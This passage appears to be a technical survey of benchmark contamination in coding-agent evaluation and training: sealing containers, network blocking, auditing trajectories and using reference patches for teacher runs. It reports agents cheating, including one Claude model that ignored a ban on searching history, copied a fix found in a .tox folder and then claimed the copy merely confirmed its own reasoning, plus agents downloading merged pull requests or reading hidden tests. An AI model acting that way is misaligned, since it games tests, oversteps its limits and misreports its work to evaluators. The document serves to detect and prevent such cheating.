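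Zheng and colleagues then measured the effect by running eight models on 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks before and after removing the later commits, using the same harness throughout. Pass@1, the share of tasks resolved with one attempt each, fell by 8.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, by 5.0 for Kimi 2.6 and by 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash. It did not rise for any of the eight models. Since the benchmark's standard set-up blocks the network, these drops should reflect the local history alone.

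Each model had only one run per condition. Opus's drop of 24 tasks is hard to attribute to chance, but Qwen's drop of 6 could easily be noise. No model improved, which is better evidence of a general effect than most of the individual figures. The drops also varied in size, so an open history distorts comparisons between models by helping some much more than others.

### Other copies on the machine

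Cleaning the repository doesn't remove copies of the answer elsewhere in the image. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task on Mako, a Python library for page templates, in which the prompt forbade searching the git history and the web. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, instead looked in a `.tox` folder, where a testing tool keeps its own installed packages, and found a corrected copy of Mako. The agent printed the source of the fixed function and reproduced it character for character, including a comment that cited an issue number. It wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already worked out, but its trajectory contained no earlier draft or hypothesis.

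This route was rare in Compagna's audit, accounting for 6 of 182 confirmed cases of cheating, but it is easy to leave open by accident. For example, Scale-SWE's script for deleting stray files makes an exception for `.tox` and `.venv` folders, presumably because the tests need the packages inside them.

Unrelated tools can also contain newer copies. Pip, Python's package installer, includes its own copy of the library requests, which is one of SWE-bench's 12 projects. An image that pairs an old requests task with a recent pip therefore contains much newer requests code. Possible remedies are deleting pip or matching its version to the task's date.

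Programs that come with the operating system raise a similar problem. Jain describes a task from a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's installed copy of jq, which was built after the fix. The bug did not appear, so the agent inferred that the developers had already fixed it and began to look for their solution. The installed copy exposed no source code, but it let the agent infer that a fix existed, and it made honest debugging harder because the agent could not reproduce the bug. Building the program from the base commit solves both problems.

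Builders can leave traces of the reference solution in the container when they validate a task. If they run the tests with the reference patch applied, Python saves compiled versions of the patched files in `__pycache__` folders. These files may remain when the builder reverts the source and saves the container. In the Django task, the corrected pattern would be readable as ordinary text in such a file. Build folders, package caches and test reports can contain similar traces.

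The safest practice is to run every validation in a throwaway copy. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a leak that occurred without one. Its tasks are chains of requests on the same repository, and in an early run the grader applied each request's hidden tests inside the agent's own container. The tests for finished requests then remained in the files that the model received for the next one. They revealed names and conventions that the new request relied on, although they did not test that request. In a second run, the builders graded a separate copy, so no hidden tests stayed behind. For the two models with clean data in both runs, the visible tests had raised success rates by 4 to 5 percentage points.

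### How much of the network to block

An agent with an open connection can get the merged pull request, the corrected file and sometimes the benchmark itself. One agent that Jain audited found a web page showing a task's hidden tests and reference patch. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan and colleagues left the network open for 642 runs of Claude Opus 5. The agent contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5.0%), and in 25 it downloaded the repository that the task came from. Their locked set-up prevented all of these contacts and downloads.

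Builders can block everything except the connection to the model, or they can leave some services open:

| Policy | What the agent can reach | How the fix could still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Full denial | Only the model | Not over the network |
| Allow-list | Package registries, the sites from which installers download libraries | A newer release of the project itself |
| Block-list | Registries and most of the web | A newer release, or a copy on a site missing from the list |

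Jain uses an allow-list of sites, which he calls a best-effort control. When he restricted access to both the repository's history and the network, two models' scores on SWE-bench Pro fell by 14 and 21 points. But an allow-list permits harmful downloads as well as innocent ones from any site on it. In the Django task, an agent could download the current version of Django from Python's package registry and read the corrected lines. A stricter proxy would block downloads of the project itself, or hide every release later than the base commit.

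*VulnBump* shows why some builders accept a looser policy. Its agents have to replace vulnerable libraries with safe versions, so they need the registries and often the upgrade guides. It blocks GitHub, several sites that mirror GitHub's files, and a security company's sites, and leaves most of the web open. This is reasonable for the task, but a block-list misses any copy its author doesn't know about.

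Blocking all network access also causes problems. An agent can't install a package that the builder forgot, and Dan and colleagues found that agents sometimes responded by building a fake version of the missing dependency outside the patch. The work then passed its tests in the agent's container but failed in a clean one, because the submitted patch didn't include the fake. Evaluations that block the network therefore also need to grade in a clean container.

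Some tests also need the internet. Liu and colleagues found nine SWE-bench Verified tasks whose reference tests contact outside services, for example by posting files to a public test site or checking live links. Agents had solved all nine with network access, but every offline run timed out, so Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, they kept the agent offline but let the grader download dependencies. A similar arrangement might have let them keep some of the nine.

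Blocking all network access looks like the better default for tasks that repair public code. The images for these tasks should already contain everything the tests need, so an agent gains little from access to a package registry and could find the answer there. An allow-list suits tasks that involve choosing or installing packages.

The network itself must enforce whichever policy the builder chooses, because many programs take their proxy settings from environment variables, which an agent with a command line can read and unset. Liu and colleagues block outgoing traffic at a level the agent doesn't control. At startup, each container also tries to reach three internal cloud-provider addresses that should be blocked, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds.

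### Testing an image before use

A builder can use the following procedure to accept or reject an image. It should run on the finished image, not an earlier build stage, with the same user account and network rules that the agent will have.

1. **Look for later history.** List all references and remotes, and ask git for the fix commit by its hash. The commit should not exist.
2. **Search for the patch's added lines.** Search every git object as well as every file on the machine. Leave out lines too common to mean anything.
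3. **Look for other copies of the project.** Compare the version of each copy, including bundled ones and system programs, with the version at the base commit.
4. **Try the network.** Request the project's page on GitHub, its newest release from a registry, and a known copy of the benchmark. All three should fail.
5. **Run the tests on the untouched repository.** The fail-to-pass tests should fail and the pass-to-pass tests should pass.
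6. **Apply the reference patch in a throwaway copy and run the tests again.** All of them should pass.
7. **Send an empty patch and the reference patch through the full grading process.** The grader should reject the empty patch, accept the reference patch, and run the expected number of tests both times.

For the Django task, the first two steps could look like this:

```
git for-each-ref
git remote
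git cat-file -e "$FIX_COMMIT"
git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch | grep -aF '[\w.@+-]+\Z'
find / -xdev -type f -exec grep -laF '[\w.@+-]+\Z' {} +
```

After a cleanup like the one by Liu and colleagues, the first two commands should print nothing, and the third should report an error because it looks up a commit that should be gone. The fourth is necessary because git compresses its objects, so an ordinary text search of the `.git` folder would miss any remaining copy of the fix. The last command searches the rest of the main file system, including compiled Python files. Package archives are also compressed, so the builder has to unpack them before running it.

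An empty search result is evidence that the fix is gone only if the search could have found it. The builder can check this by running the same commands on the image before cleaning, where they should find the later commit and the corrected line.

Steps 5 and 6 repeat the usual validation of a new task, this time on the sealed image. They catch tasks that the sealing broke and some that were already faulty. Liu and colleagues excluded 17 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks: the nine that needed the network, three whose recorded test names didn't match the log, two with images in which the test tool could no longer collect the tests, two whose reference patches failed their own tests, and one that passed before any edit. Epoch AI likewise scores only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own machines.

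Step 7 checks the grader. Some test tools report success when they find no tests, so the harness in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) counts the hidden tests that the tool can find and records a failure if there are none. The harness also restores any file that the hidden tests will change, because an agent's edits to the same file can otherwise make a correct solution impossible to grade, as Dan and colleagues found with SWE-bench Pro's old grader.

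A fixed list of checks will miss routes that nobody has thought of. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) repaired several tasks that agents had exploited, and found that blocking the recorded route could leave the same information reachable by another. They therefore rebuild each repaired task, replay the old exploit to check that it fails, and confirm that the reference solution still earns full credit. Then they run agents on the task again and inspect every passing attempt. No attempt on the final versions reached the protected information. If no agent passes legitimately after a repair, they describe the task as sealed but not yet validated, since the repair may have made it impossible.

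Luo and colleagues report that, before training begins, the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 model runs an agent whose only job is to find leaks. The agent tries the known exploits in each environment and searches for new ones, and the team tightens the environment in response.

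## Building training trajectories with the reference patch in hand

In a sealed environment, a teacher model has to solve each task itself, and it often can't. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) shows how much training data is lost as a result. It tested two strong teachers, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5, on SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 real issues from 11 Python projects. Qwen3-Coder-480B never produced a passing patch for 70.2% of the tasks, and GLM-5 never did for 64.7%, so rejection sampling kept nothing from those tasks. Four passes by the Qwen model only raised the share of tasks with at least one success from about 29% to 34.3%.

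In 7.6% of the Qwen model's passing runs and 9.3% of GLM-5's, the agent used up its 100 steps without finishing properly, but the code it left behind happened to pass the tests.

Every task has a reference patch. If we showed it to the teacher and asked for a run that ends in the same fix, nearly all such runs would pass, but the teacher would no longer have to find the fix. For example, the fix for one bug in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, changes one call on one line. A teacher that has seen this fix can open the right file at line 197 and name the cause before it has reproduced the bug or read any code.

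The student then imitates this run without the patch. Training minimises

L = −E[log π(yₜ | hₜ)],

where hₜ is the prefix before step t, yₜ is the teacher's step, π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the student gives to that step, and E is the average over all steps in the training set. The patch doesn't appear in the formula, so the student learns to name a cause before looking, and on a new bug that cause will often be wrong.

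### When the teacher knows the answer

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues used known answers to help train a model to reason through questions. They had the model write out its reasoning and kept whatever led to a correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer.

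Researchers call information that the teacher sees and the student doesn't "privileged information". In 2026 much of the work on it concerned on-policy self-distillation, which Robert and Qader (2026) review for mathematical problems in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In this method, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher also sees the reference solution, and at each point in the student's text it gives its own probabilities for the next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Leaky Students* (2026) explains that the reference solution therefore influences the student through the teacher's probabilities, even though the student never sees it.

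A teacher model that is given the answer doesn't need to reconsider, so it assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student model learns to stop using these words, although it would have caught its own mistakes by reconsidering. Robert and Qader describe experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which this lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. Giving the teacher the answer helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.

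The kind of help also matters. Yu and colleagues, also cited in the review, had a strong teacher train a weaker student. The student scored 59.5 on an exam benchmark when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints. Robert and Qader conclude from such results that privileged information helps only if the student could work it out for itself when tested. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites comparisons that found gains without a solution to the problem at hand, so the answer may not be necessary.

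Most of this evidence comes from recent preprints on mathematics, with models of a few billion parameters at most, but the rule seems to fit repository repair too. An agent can find the faulty file by investigating, so the teacher may use the file's location if the trajectory includes the investigation. The teacher shouldn't use an arbitrary name that the developers picked, because no investigation will reveal it.

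### Turning the patch into a graph

*From Patches to Trajectories* describes a method called P2T, which uses the reference patch to steer and score a run without showing the patch to the model that writes most of the steps. P2T first turns the patch into a graph of what a developer would need to know or produce before the fix makes sense.

Each node in the graph has a statement, a type and an "unlocker", the action that would establish it. Some nodes are facts, which an agent can learn by reading files or running code. Others are milestones, such as a script that reproduces the bug, an analysis of the cause, a plan, an edit or a validation run. Arrows show which nodes must come before others.

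Two model agents build the graph. The proposer works backwards from the patch and suggests nodes that would close the gap between the issue and the fix. It has to carry out each action and record the real output. The critic then removes or corrects nodes under these rules:

- A fact may describe the code before the fix, but not the fix.
- An unlocker may not refer to the patch, the hidden tests or hidden hints.
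- Repeating an action on the unrepaired repository must give the recorded output.
- An analysis must precede the plan, a plan must precede the edit, and an edit must precede its validation.
- Each fact may make only one claim.
- The edits must match the current source and together reproduce the patch.

The two agents took turns for up to six rounds, and 96% of the graphs settled by the third. The team built graphs for 1,815 tasks, with a median of 18 nodes each. About two-thirds of the nodes were facts an agent could learn by reading the repository.

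One weakness is that the critic's prompt includes the patch, although the published algorithm leaves it out of the critic's inputs. The critic has to decide whether a developer who didn't know the fix could have thought of an action. That is hard to judge with the patch in the prompt, because an arbitrary choice can look obvious in hindsight.

### Writing the run

P2T writes the trajectory in overlapping windows of ten steps. A blinded teacher, given only the information an ordinary agent would have, writes two continuations of the current prefix in separate copies of the environment. Another model, the curator, may rewrite one step in each. It is given the prefix and one target node from the graph, and writes a step that moves towards that node. P2T then resets the environment to that point, runs the new step and lets the blinded teacher continue. This gives up to four candidates per window.

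A verifier model checks which nodes each step has established. A node counts only if the run contains a suitable action and the resulting output supports the statement. The verifier judges from the prefix and can't inspect the repository itself. The progress score for step t is

Progₜ = |Nₜ| / max(|Aₜ₋₁|, 1) × 1[Nₜ ⊆ Aₜ₋₁].

The symbols mean the following:

- Nₜ is the set of nodes that step t newly establishes. If Uₜ is the set established by the end of step t, then Nₜ = Uₜ \ Uₜ₋₁.
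- Aₜ₋₁ is the set of nodes available before the step: those not yet established whose prerequisites all are.
- The vertical bars count the nodes in a set, and taking the maximum with 1 avoids division by zero.
- 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ⊆ means that every member of the first set is in the second.

A step that establishes one of four available nodes therefore scores 0.25. If it also establishes a node whose prerequisites are missing, it scores 0.

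The curator's rewritten steps must also pass a groundedness check:

Ground(y, h) = 1[Ents(y) ⊆ Obs(h)] × Claim(y, h).

Here y is the rewritten step and h is the prefix before it. Ents(y) is the set of file paths, function names and other identifiers in the step, and Obs(h) is the set of identifiers in the prefix. Claim(y, h) is 1 if a judge model, given neither the patch nor the target node, finds that the prefix supports every claim in the step, and 0 otherwise. A step fails if it contains an identifier that is not in the prefix or a claim that the prefix does not support.

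P2T computes a candidate's total score by adding up its progress scores and multiplying the sum by its groundedness result, which it sets to 1 for candidates without a rewritten step. It picks the shortest candidate whose total reaches a set minimum, or the highest-scoring one if none does. It keeps only about the first half of that candidate and starts a new window from there. When the agent submits its patch, P2T discards the whole run if the tests fail.

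If a rewritten step fails the check, the curator is not allowed to retry the same position and target in that window. Unlimited attempts would let it search for wording that gets a leaked conclusion past the judge.

### The moto bug

The moto task, number 6041, concerns a function that should return the security rules for one group but returns those for every group. The developers changed one line:

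```
-    filters = self._get_param("Filter")
+    filters = self._filters_from_querystring()
```

The old call looks for a parameter named exactly `Filter`, but real requests use names such as `Filter.1.Name`. It finds nothing, so the function applies no filter.

In the first round, the proposer offered as a fact that the fix is to call `_filters_from_querystring()` on line 197. The critic rejected this because it was the patch itself, and requested a fact about the faulty line, another about the correct pattern elsewhere in the code, and a plan that combines the two. The finished graph has ten facts and six milestones.

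By step 22 the blinded teacher had reproduced the bug and found the faulty line. The neighbouring function `describe_security_groups` reads its filters with the correct helper, but the teacher didn't look there. Instead, without the curator's help, it spent another 100 steps changing backend code and broke an existing test.

The curator replaced an empty step with a search of the neighbouring function because it might show how this file normally reads filters. The file and function names had already appeared, and the judge accepted the reasoning. The judge would have rejected a step claiming that `_get_param` fails because it needs an exact match, since the agent hadn't yet read that function.

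The search established one of four available facts, which added 0.25. That made new facts available, and the blinded teacher then established one of five (0.20) and later one of four (0.25), for a total of 0.70.

| Candidate | Facts established | Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First continuation, unedited | 1 | 0.25 | 4,700 |
| Second continuation, unedited | 2 | 0.58 | 8,700 |
| Second continuation, one step rewritten | 3 | 0.70 | 5,400 |
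| First continuation, one step rewritten | 3 | 0.70 | 4,300 |

P2T picked the last candidate because it was the shortest with a score above the minimum of 0.5. The study's text puts both unedited candidates below that minimum, but its table lists a score of 0.58 for one of them. The choice is the same either way. The run kept the first four steps and later arrived at the one-line fix.

### Gains in resolve rate

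The team trained two student models, the 32-billion and 14-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the results with the Qwen teacher.

| Training data | 32B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Rejection sampling, four passes | 43.2% | not tested |
| P2T, cut to the size of the rejection-sampled set | 42.4% | 37.6% |
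| P2T without the groundedness check | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| P2T without the preference for short candidates | 48.8% | not reported |
| P2T in full | 50.4% | 43.2% |

The full method gained 10.8 points for the larger student and 7.2 for the smaller. With GLM-5 as the teacher, the gains were 10.6 and 8.0. The larger student's cost also fell from $0.92 to $0.78 per task because its runs were shorter.

Most of the gain came with the extra trajectories. When the P2T data was cut to the size of the rejection-sampled set, the larger student beat rejection sampling by only 2.8 points, or 14 tasks out of 500. Each result comes from one attempt per task, so a difference that small could be chance. Stronger evidence is that the reduced set beat rejection sampling for both students, with both teachers, on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Even so, the method helps mainly by producing usable runs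 for tasks the blind teacher fails.

The four-pass baseline used about 272 GPU-hours against 226 for P2T, but its student still finished 7.2 points behind, so extra computing time doesn't explain the result.

Without the groundedness check, the larger student fell to 43.2%, the same score that four passes of plain rejection sampling achieved. The smaller student dropped 8.2 points to 35.0%, which erased its gain and left it just five tasks below its baseline. This is the best evidence in the study that unsupported steps harm a student even when every run ends in a correct patch.

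The experiment doesn't show which half of the check was responsible for its effect. The identifier test rejected 13.4% of the curator's rewritten steps, and the judge also rejected 91% of those, so only about 1% of all rewritten steps failed the identifier test alone. The judge probably matters more, but the identifier test is still worth keeping because it needs no model.

### Whether the patch still gets through

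*From Patches to Trajectories* describes P2T as never exposing the patch to the student. This is true in that no training example includes the patch as an input, but information from the patch can still reach the student through the graph, gaps in the check, and the choice of steps.

The graph is close to an answer key. In one experiment, the team gave the blinded teachers progressively more of it. With only the issue, they resolved 29% and 35% of the training tasks. Adding the facts raised this to 65% and 61%, and adding the reproduction script raised it to 84% and 89%. With everything up to the plan for the fix, they resolved 94% and 97%. The team offers these results as evidence that the graph contains real prerequisites for the fix. The results also show that a builder has to hide the graph as carefully as the patch. The complete graph contains the patch, since its edit nodes have to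 reproduce it.

A second test avoids this problem by measuring how many of the graph's nodes the teachers established without seeing the graph. Success rates were 10% and 19% in the fifth of runs that covered the fewest nodes, and 53% and 66% in the fifth that covered the most. This supports the view that the facts are useful discoveries, but the correlation is modest, at about 0.36.

The curator is the most direct route for a leak. It receives the unlocker of its target node, though not the patch itself. If the target is an edit, which the published algorithm doesn't exclude, the unlocker contains the new code. The run should have established the cause and a plan by then, so copying the edit might be justified, but only the groundedness check ensures that it is.

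That check covers only the steps the curator rewrites. P2T assumes that everything the blinded teacher writes is grounded, but a blinded teacher can still remember or look up the fix. The identifier test also counts the agent's own earlier messages as part of what it has seen, so a name the teacher recalled passes once the teacher has written it.

Using the patch to choose which attempts to keep can leak information even if the teacher never saw the patch. Suppose a blinded teacher opens the right file first in 10% of its attempts, purely by luck. If a builder samples four attempts and uses the patch to choose among them, at least one will be lucky 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The teacher really took every step in the chosen run, and a groundedness check would pass it, but the student sees the lucky choice more than three times as often as the teacher makes it.

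A choice among four candidates can convey at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. P2T's trajectories average about 72 steps, and it commits about five steps at a time, so each trajectory involves about 15 choices and they can convey at most about 30 bits. That is enough in principle to single out one item from a billion. The actual amount is probably far smaller, since many choices depend on length, but the curator's decisions about which step to rewrite add to it.

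Whether this harms the student depends on whether the prefix contains clues that point to the right file. If it does, selection teaches the student to notice them, as the builder wants. If it doesn't, selection teaches the student to trust lucky guesses. The curator's search in the moto task is between these two cases. A good developer might well check the neighbouring function, but the curator chose that search over many other sensible ones because the graph pointed there.

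One experiment offers weak evidence that patch-guided selection helps less than its success rate suggests. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model with access to the answer choose among several candidate actions at every step. This solved many tasks that the agent had failed, but a 72-billion-parameter student trained on the runs reached only 45.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 44.0% for plain rejection sampling. They attribute the small gain to the unnatural mix of actions that results from choosing at every step. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from leaked information, which would produce the same pattern.

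The P2T study leaves several other questions open:

- It doesn't count unsupported steps in the finished trajectories or report how often human reviewers agree with the judge.
- It has no comparison in which something unrelated to the patch guides the rewritten steps. Such a comparison could show how much of the gain depends on leaked information.
- It doesn't compare P2T with a teacher that sees the full patch or a hint.
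- It gives each trained student one attempt per task. Robert and Qader warn that an over-informed teacher can narrow a student's range of approaches, which shows only when the student gets several attempts.
- It uses one harness and one family of students.

The study's conclusion also mentions a "surprisal trust region", which would presumably limit how unlikely a chosen step may be. This limit could reduce leakage through selection, but the published algorithm doesn't include it.

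### Choosing what the teacher may see

A builder can hide the reference patch from the teacher model, give the teacher a hint, use the patch to choose among the teacher's steps, or show it the whole patch. No published study compares all four on the same tasks and student models.

**A blind teacher**, which writes the steps without the patch, is the safest choice if the environment is sealed. *MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes the seal easier to check by choosing tasks in which the agent has to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. It scans the copy for readable source code and rejects the task if any remains. Repair tasks need the source, so the builder has to hide the fix instead. In *Sage-A1.5* (2026), the grader takes the hidden tests from the commit that contains the fix, so the builders restore that commit's objects only after the agent has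 stopped. They also audit the runs for leaked solutions, and filtering out such runs still matters when the teacher is blind.

**Hints** recover many of the tasks that a blind teacher fails. The pipeline in *SWE-Bench++* (2025) adds important function signatures and dependencies from the patch to the agent's prompt. This raised success on a set of hard tasks from 0% to about 70%. Another model then rewrites the agent's reasoning to remove mentions of the hint. The agent still goes to the functions named in the hint, though, and the rewritten reasoning may not give the real reason.

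Wang and colleagues use shorter hints. A model compares a failed run with the patch and writes two or three sentences, which the agent gets along with the issue on its next attempt. Their student model reached 51.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.2 points above rejection sampling. With five attempts per task, the lead shrank to 3 points.

But a short hint can still contain the answer. In one pandas task, a user asks for a new argument called `suffixes`, but the hint gives the name as `result_names` and includes its default values. An agent would not find that name by reading the repository. If the builder removes the hint before training, the student trains on a trajectory in which the agent ignores the user's wording for no visible reason, but keeping the hint teaches the student to follow advice that it won't have later.

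A builder can screen hints before the agent sees them. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) tests two types of hints. One names the file, function and edit, while the other describes only how the repair works, without paths, identifiers or code. The second type is much closer to what the agent could work out itself. Names that the tests require belong in the task statement rather than the hint.

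Another option is to write the guidance as one of the agent's own steps. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with information from failed tests instead of the patch. The paper reports that agents given an outside hint often recited it or quoted hidden test names, and that those passages made no sense once the hint was removed. SPROUT therefore returns a failed run to an earlier point and adds a step in the agent's own voice, which stays in the training data. For training, a judge rejects steps that mention hidden tests or don't follow naturally from the steps before them.

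A natural-sounding step can still carry a lot of information. In a test on DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 85.8% of tasks with these steps, compared with 49.6% when it returned to an earlier point without one. SPROUT acknowledges that removing the private analysis from the student's input doesn't remove its influence on the run.

**Patch-guided selection** uses the patch to decide which of the teacher's steps to keep, without giving the teacher any hint. P2T combines this with occasional rewriting. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores several candidate actions at each step, partly by how well a proposed edit matches the hidden repair. It also saves the rejected actions as negative examples, so the patch influences both what the student imitates and what it learns to avoid. A groundedness check is necessary here but can't detect lucky choices. To filter those out, a builder can sample the blind teacher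 repeatedly from the same prefix and drop any chosen step that the teacher almost never takes.

Showing the teacher **the full patch** gives the most complete data, but its reasoning is the least honest. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a finished repository and asks it to simulate the work that produced it. The method then tries different versions of each thought z and keeps the one that makes the known code x most probable, maximising log p(x | z). This rewards leakage, because a thought that quoted the code would score best. Zeng and colleagues expect invented details in their data, so they mix it with much other text and use it for further pretraining, not for fine-tuning an agent. Anyone who wanted agent trajectories from a full-patch teacher would have to check every step for groundedness, and so many steps would probably fail that P2T's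 approach looks more practical.

| What the teacher gets | How the answer can still reach the student | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | The teacher looks up or remembers the fix | A sealed environment and an audit of the runs |
| A hint | The hint contains names or code, or leaves unexplained actions behind | A comparison of the hint with the patch, then a groundedness check on every step without the hint |
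| Patch-guided selection | Lucky steps survive too often | A groundedness check, and a limit on how rarely the blind teacher would take a chosen step |
| The full patch | Any step may depend on the fix | A groundedness check on every step, with no exemption for the teacher's own writing |

For fine-tuning, it makes sense to have a teacher model try each task without seeing the patch, and to use the patch only where that attempt fails. This limits the risk to tasks that would otherwise yield no usable trajectory. The builder should also record which method produced each trajectory. They can then train one student with the patch-assisted runs and one without, and compare the two on projects outside the training set to see whether those runs help.

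## Checking trajectories for looked-up answers

Hiding the patch from the teacher doesn't help if the agent finds it some other way, and many existing runs come from unsealed environments. The record of the run is then the best evidence of where a fix came from. Checks on that record range from a text search that takes seconds to models that read every step. Builders usually apply the cheap checks to every run and the expensive ones only to the runs those flag. This saves money, but any lookup the cheap checks miss goes undetected.

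For *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent and audited 2,499 of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. They published much of one run, which makes a good test case. The task, django-14122, was to fix a bug in which a default sort order wrongly affected how Django grouped database rows. The agent had an open network connection, and at step 27 it downloaded the merged pull request's changes from GitHub. It then submitted almost the same patch and passed.

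### Telling commands and addresses

The cheapest check is a text search of the agent's commands. Useful patterns include:

- git commands that reach beyond the current branch, such as `git log --all`, or `git fsck`, which can list unreachable objects
- GitHub addresses that contain the project's name and the task's issue or pull request number
- downloads of the project itself as a package
- searches of the history for the issue number

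This check would have caught the Django run, because the URL in its download command contains the pull request number. It would also catch a case in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), where an agent found the fix for a flaw in an HTML-cleaning library with a single `git log` query for issue 56. An agent in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) writes a question about what pull request 8486 was, then searches the log for that number.

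But most matches are false alarms. Kim and colleagues' search rules, which also covered tampering with tests, flagged 546 runs, and a panel of judge models confirmed 31 of them, or 5.7%. The false alarms came largely from ordinary work, such as reading old commits to see when a bug appeared, downloading a data file linked in the issue, or using git to review the agent's own edits.

Some evaluators accept false alarms. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts a successful run as failed if it contains `git log` or `git show`, unless the agent's configuration already blocks those commands. This rule is easy to apply, but it fails agents that use past history legitimately. If the builder has already removed future history, most of the behaviour it penalises is harmless.

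A better rule separates past history from future history. Kim and colleagues give most weight to dates, so a commit older than the base commit is normally safe to read. But a developer can write a commit in March and merge it in June, after a base commit from May. Git can settle the matter directly:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$SEEN_COMMIT" "$BASE_COMMIT"
```

The command succeeds if the commit the agent read is in the base commit's history. The auditor has to run it in a full copy of the repository, since a cleaned copy no longer contains the later commits. Issue numbers are a poor substitute for this test because SWE-bench names its Django tasks after GitHub pull requests, while Django's commit messages cite tickets from a separate tracker. A higher number therefore doesn't mean a later date.

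Even past commits can contain the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that when a bug is a regression, an older commit to another file may already show the right code. Most auditors allow agents to use such commits.

Searching an agent's commands can also help check whether a leak has been fixed. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, looks for commands that search the commit history for the issue's key or number. It flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts (28.3%) at first and 4 (1.1%) after its builders removed later commits and anonymised the working folders' names. Anonymising the folder names may have mattered as much as removing the commits, if the names had told the agent which issue to search for.

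### Comparing the agent's patch with the reference

Comparing patches can catch copying that left no suspicious command. Plain text comparison works badly because a copied fix with a new comment and a different error message looks like new work. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, designed a score called DiffBLEU for repairs of security flaws in C and C++:

DiffBLEU = α·BLEU(Δᵣ, Δ꜀) + β·BLEU_w(Δᵣ, Δ꜀) + γ·Match_ast(Cᵣ, C꜀) + δ·Match_df(Cᵣ, C꜀)

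Δᵣ is the developers' changes and Δ꜀ is the agent's, while Cᵣ and C꜀ are the relevant surrounding code for each. BLEU measures how many short sequences of symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the reference, and BLEU_w gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. Match_ast compares the grammatical structure of the code, and Match_df compares how values pass between variables. The other Greek letters are weights. Before comparing the patches, the method separates added lines from removed ones, deletes comments and replaces fixed values with placeholders.

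On a benchmark of 300 such repairs, an average of 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' patches. Shen and colleagues treat this as a sign of memorisation, but the agents could equally have looked up the fix, or the fix could have been obvious enough that agent and developer wrote it independently.

The comments that DiffBLEU deletes can be the best evidence of copying. Two people may well write the same boundary check but rarely explain it in the same words. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on django-16950 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later fix in the git history, noted that the codebase didn't have it yet, and reproduced it along with its explanatory comments. An auditor should therefore compare comments and messages separately.

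As with the username bug, a match on a short fix is weak evidence that the agent looked it up. In django-14122, the reference patch puts five existing lines under one new condition, and the agent's version differs only in a comment's capitalization and line breaks. This match is a reason to inspect the run, but the download proves that the agent looked up the fix.

For longer patches, the distribution of similarity scores is more informative than any single score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), verbatim copying would produce a cluster of patches with a similarity near 1.0, and its refactoring tasks show no such cluster. *DDBench* (2026), another benchmark of distributed systems, compared 204 passing patches with the developers' fixes. Of these, 44 had no line in common with the fix. Of 155 overlapping patches that its tools could fully parse, 38 were logically equivalent to the fix and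 90 overlapped only in part.

Low similarity doesn't clear an agent, however. It may have read the fix and rewritten it, or learned only which file to edit.

### Tracing where each decisive fact first appeared

A more thorough check starts from the facts that the patch depends on, such as a new name, an unusual value or the choice of file. For each one, the auditor finds the first place in the trajectory where it appears. There are four possibilities:

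| First appearance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The task statement | The agent was given it |
| A file or commit from the base version | Ordinary investigation |
| Output that shows later or outside material | A lookup |
| The agent's own text, with nothing before it | Inference, a guess or memory |

The groundedness check in *From Patches to Trajectories* tests whether a name has appeared before. The check described here also traces where the name came from. In the Django run, four steps after the download, the agent tried to run the hidden test by its exact name, `test_default_ordering_does_not_affect_group_by`. That test didn't exist at the base commit, so the name would be strong evidence of a lookup even if the agent had then written a completely different patch.

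Tracing also catches leaks from commands that don't look suspicious. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) tests whether agents can find the files that a fix should change. Its audit paired each of 80,403 actions with the output it produced. In 44 runs, agents had searched the machine's shared temporary folder, usually because they guessed that the repository was there. In four of those runs, the output included files from the researchers' analysis that listed the answers.

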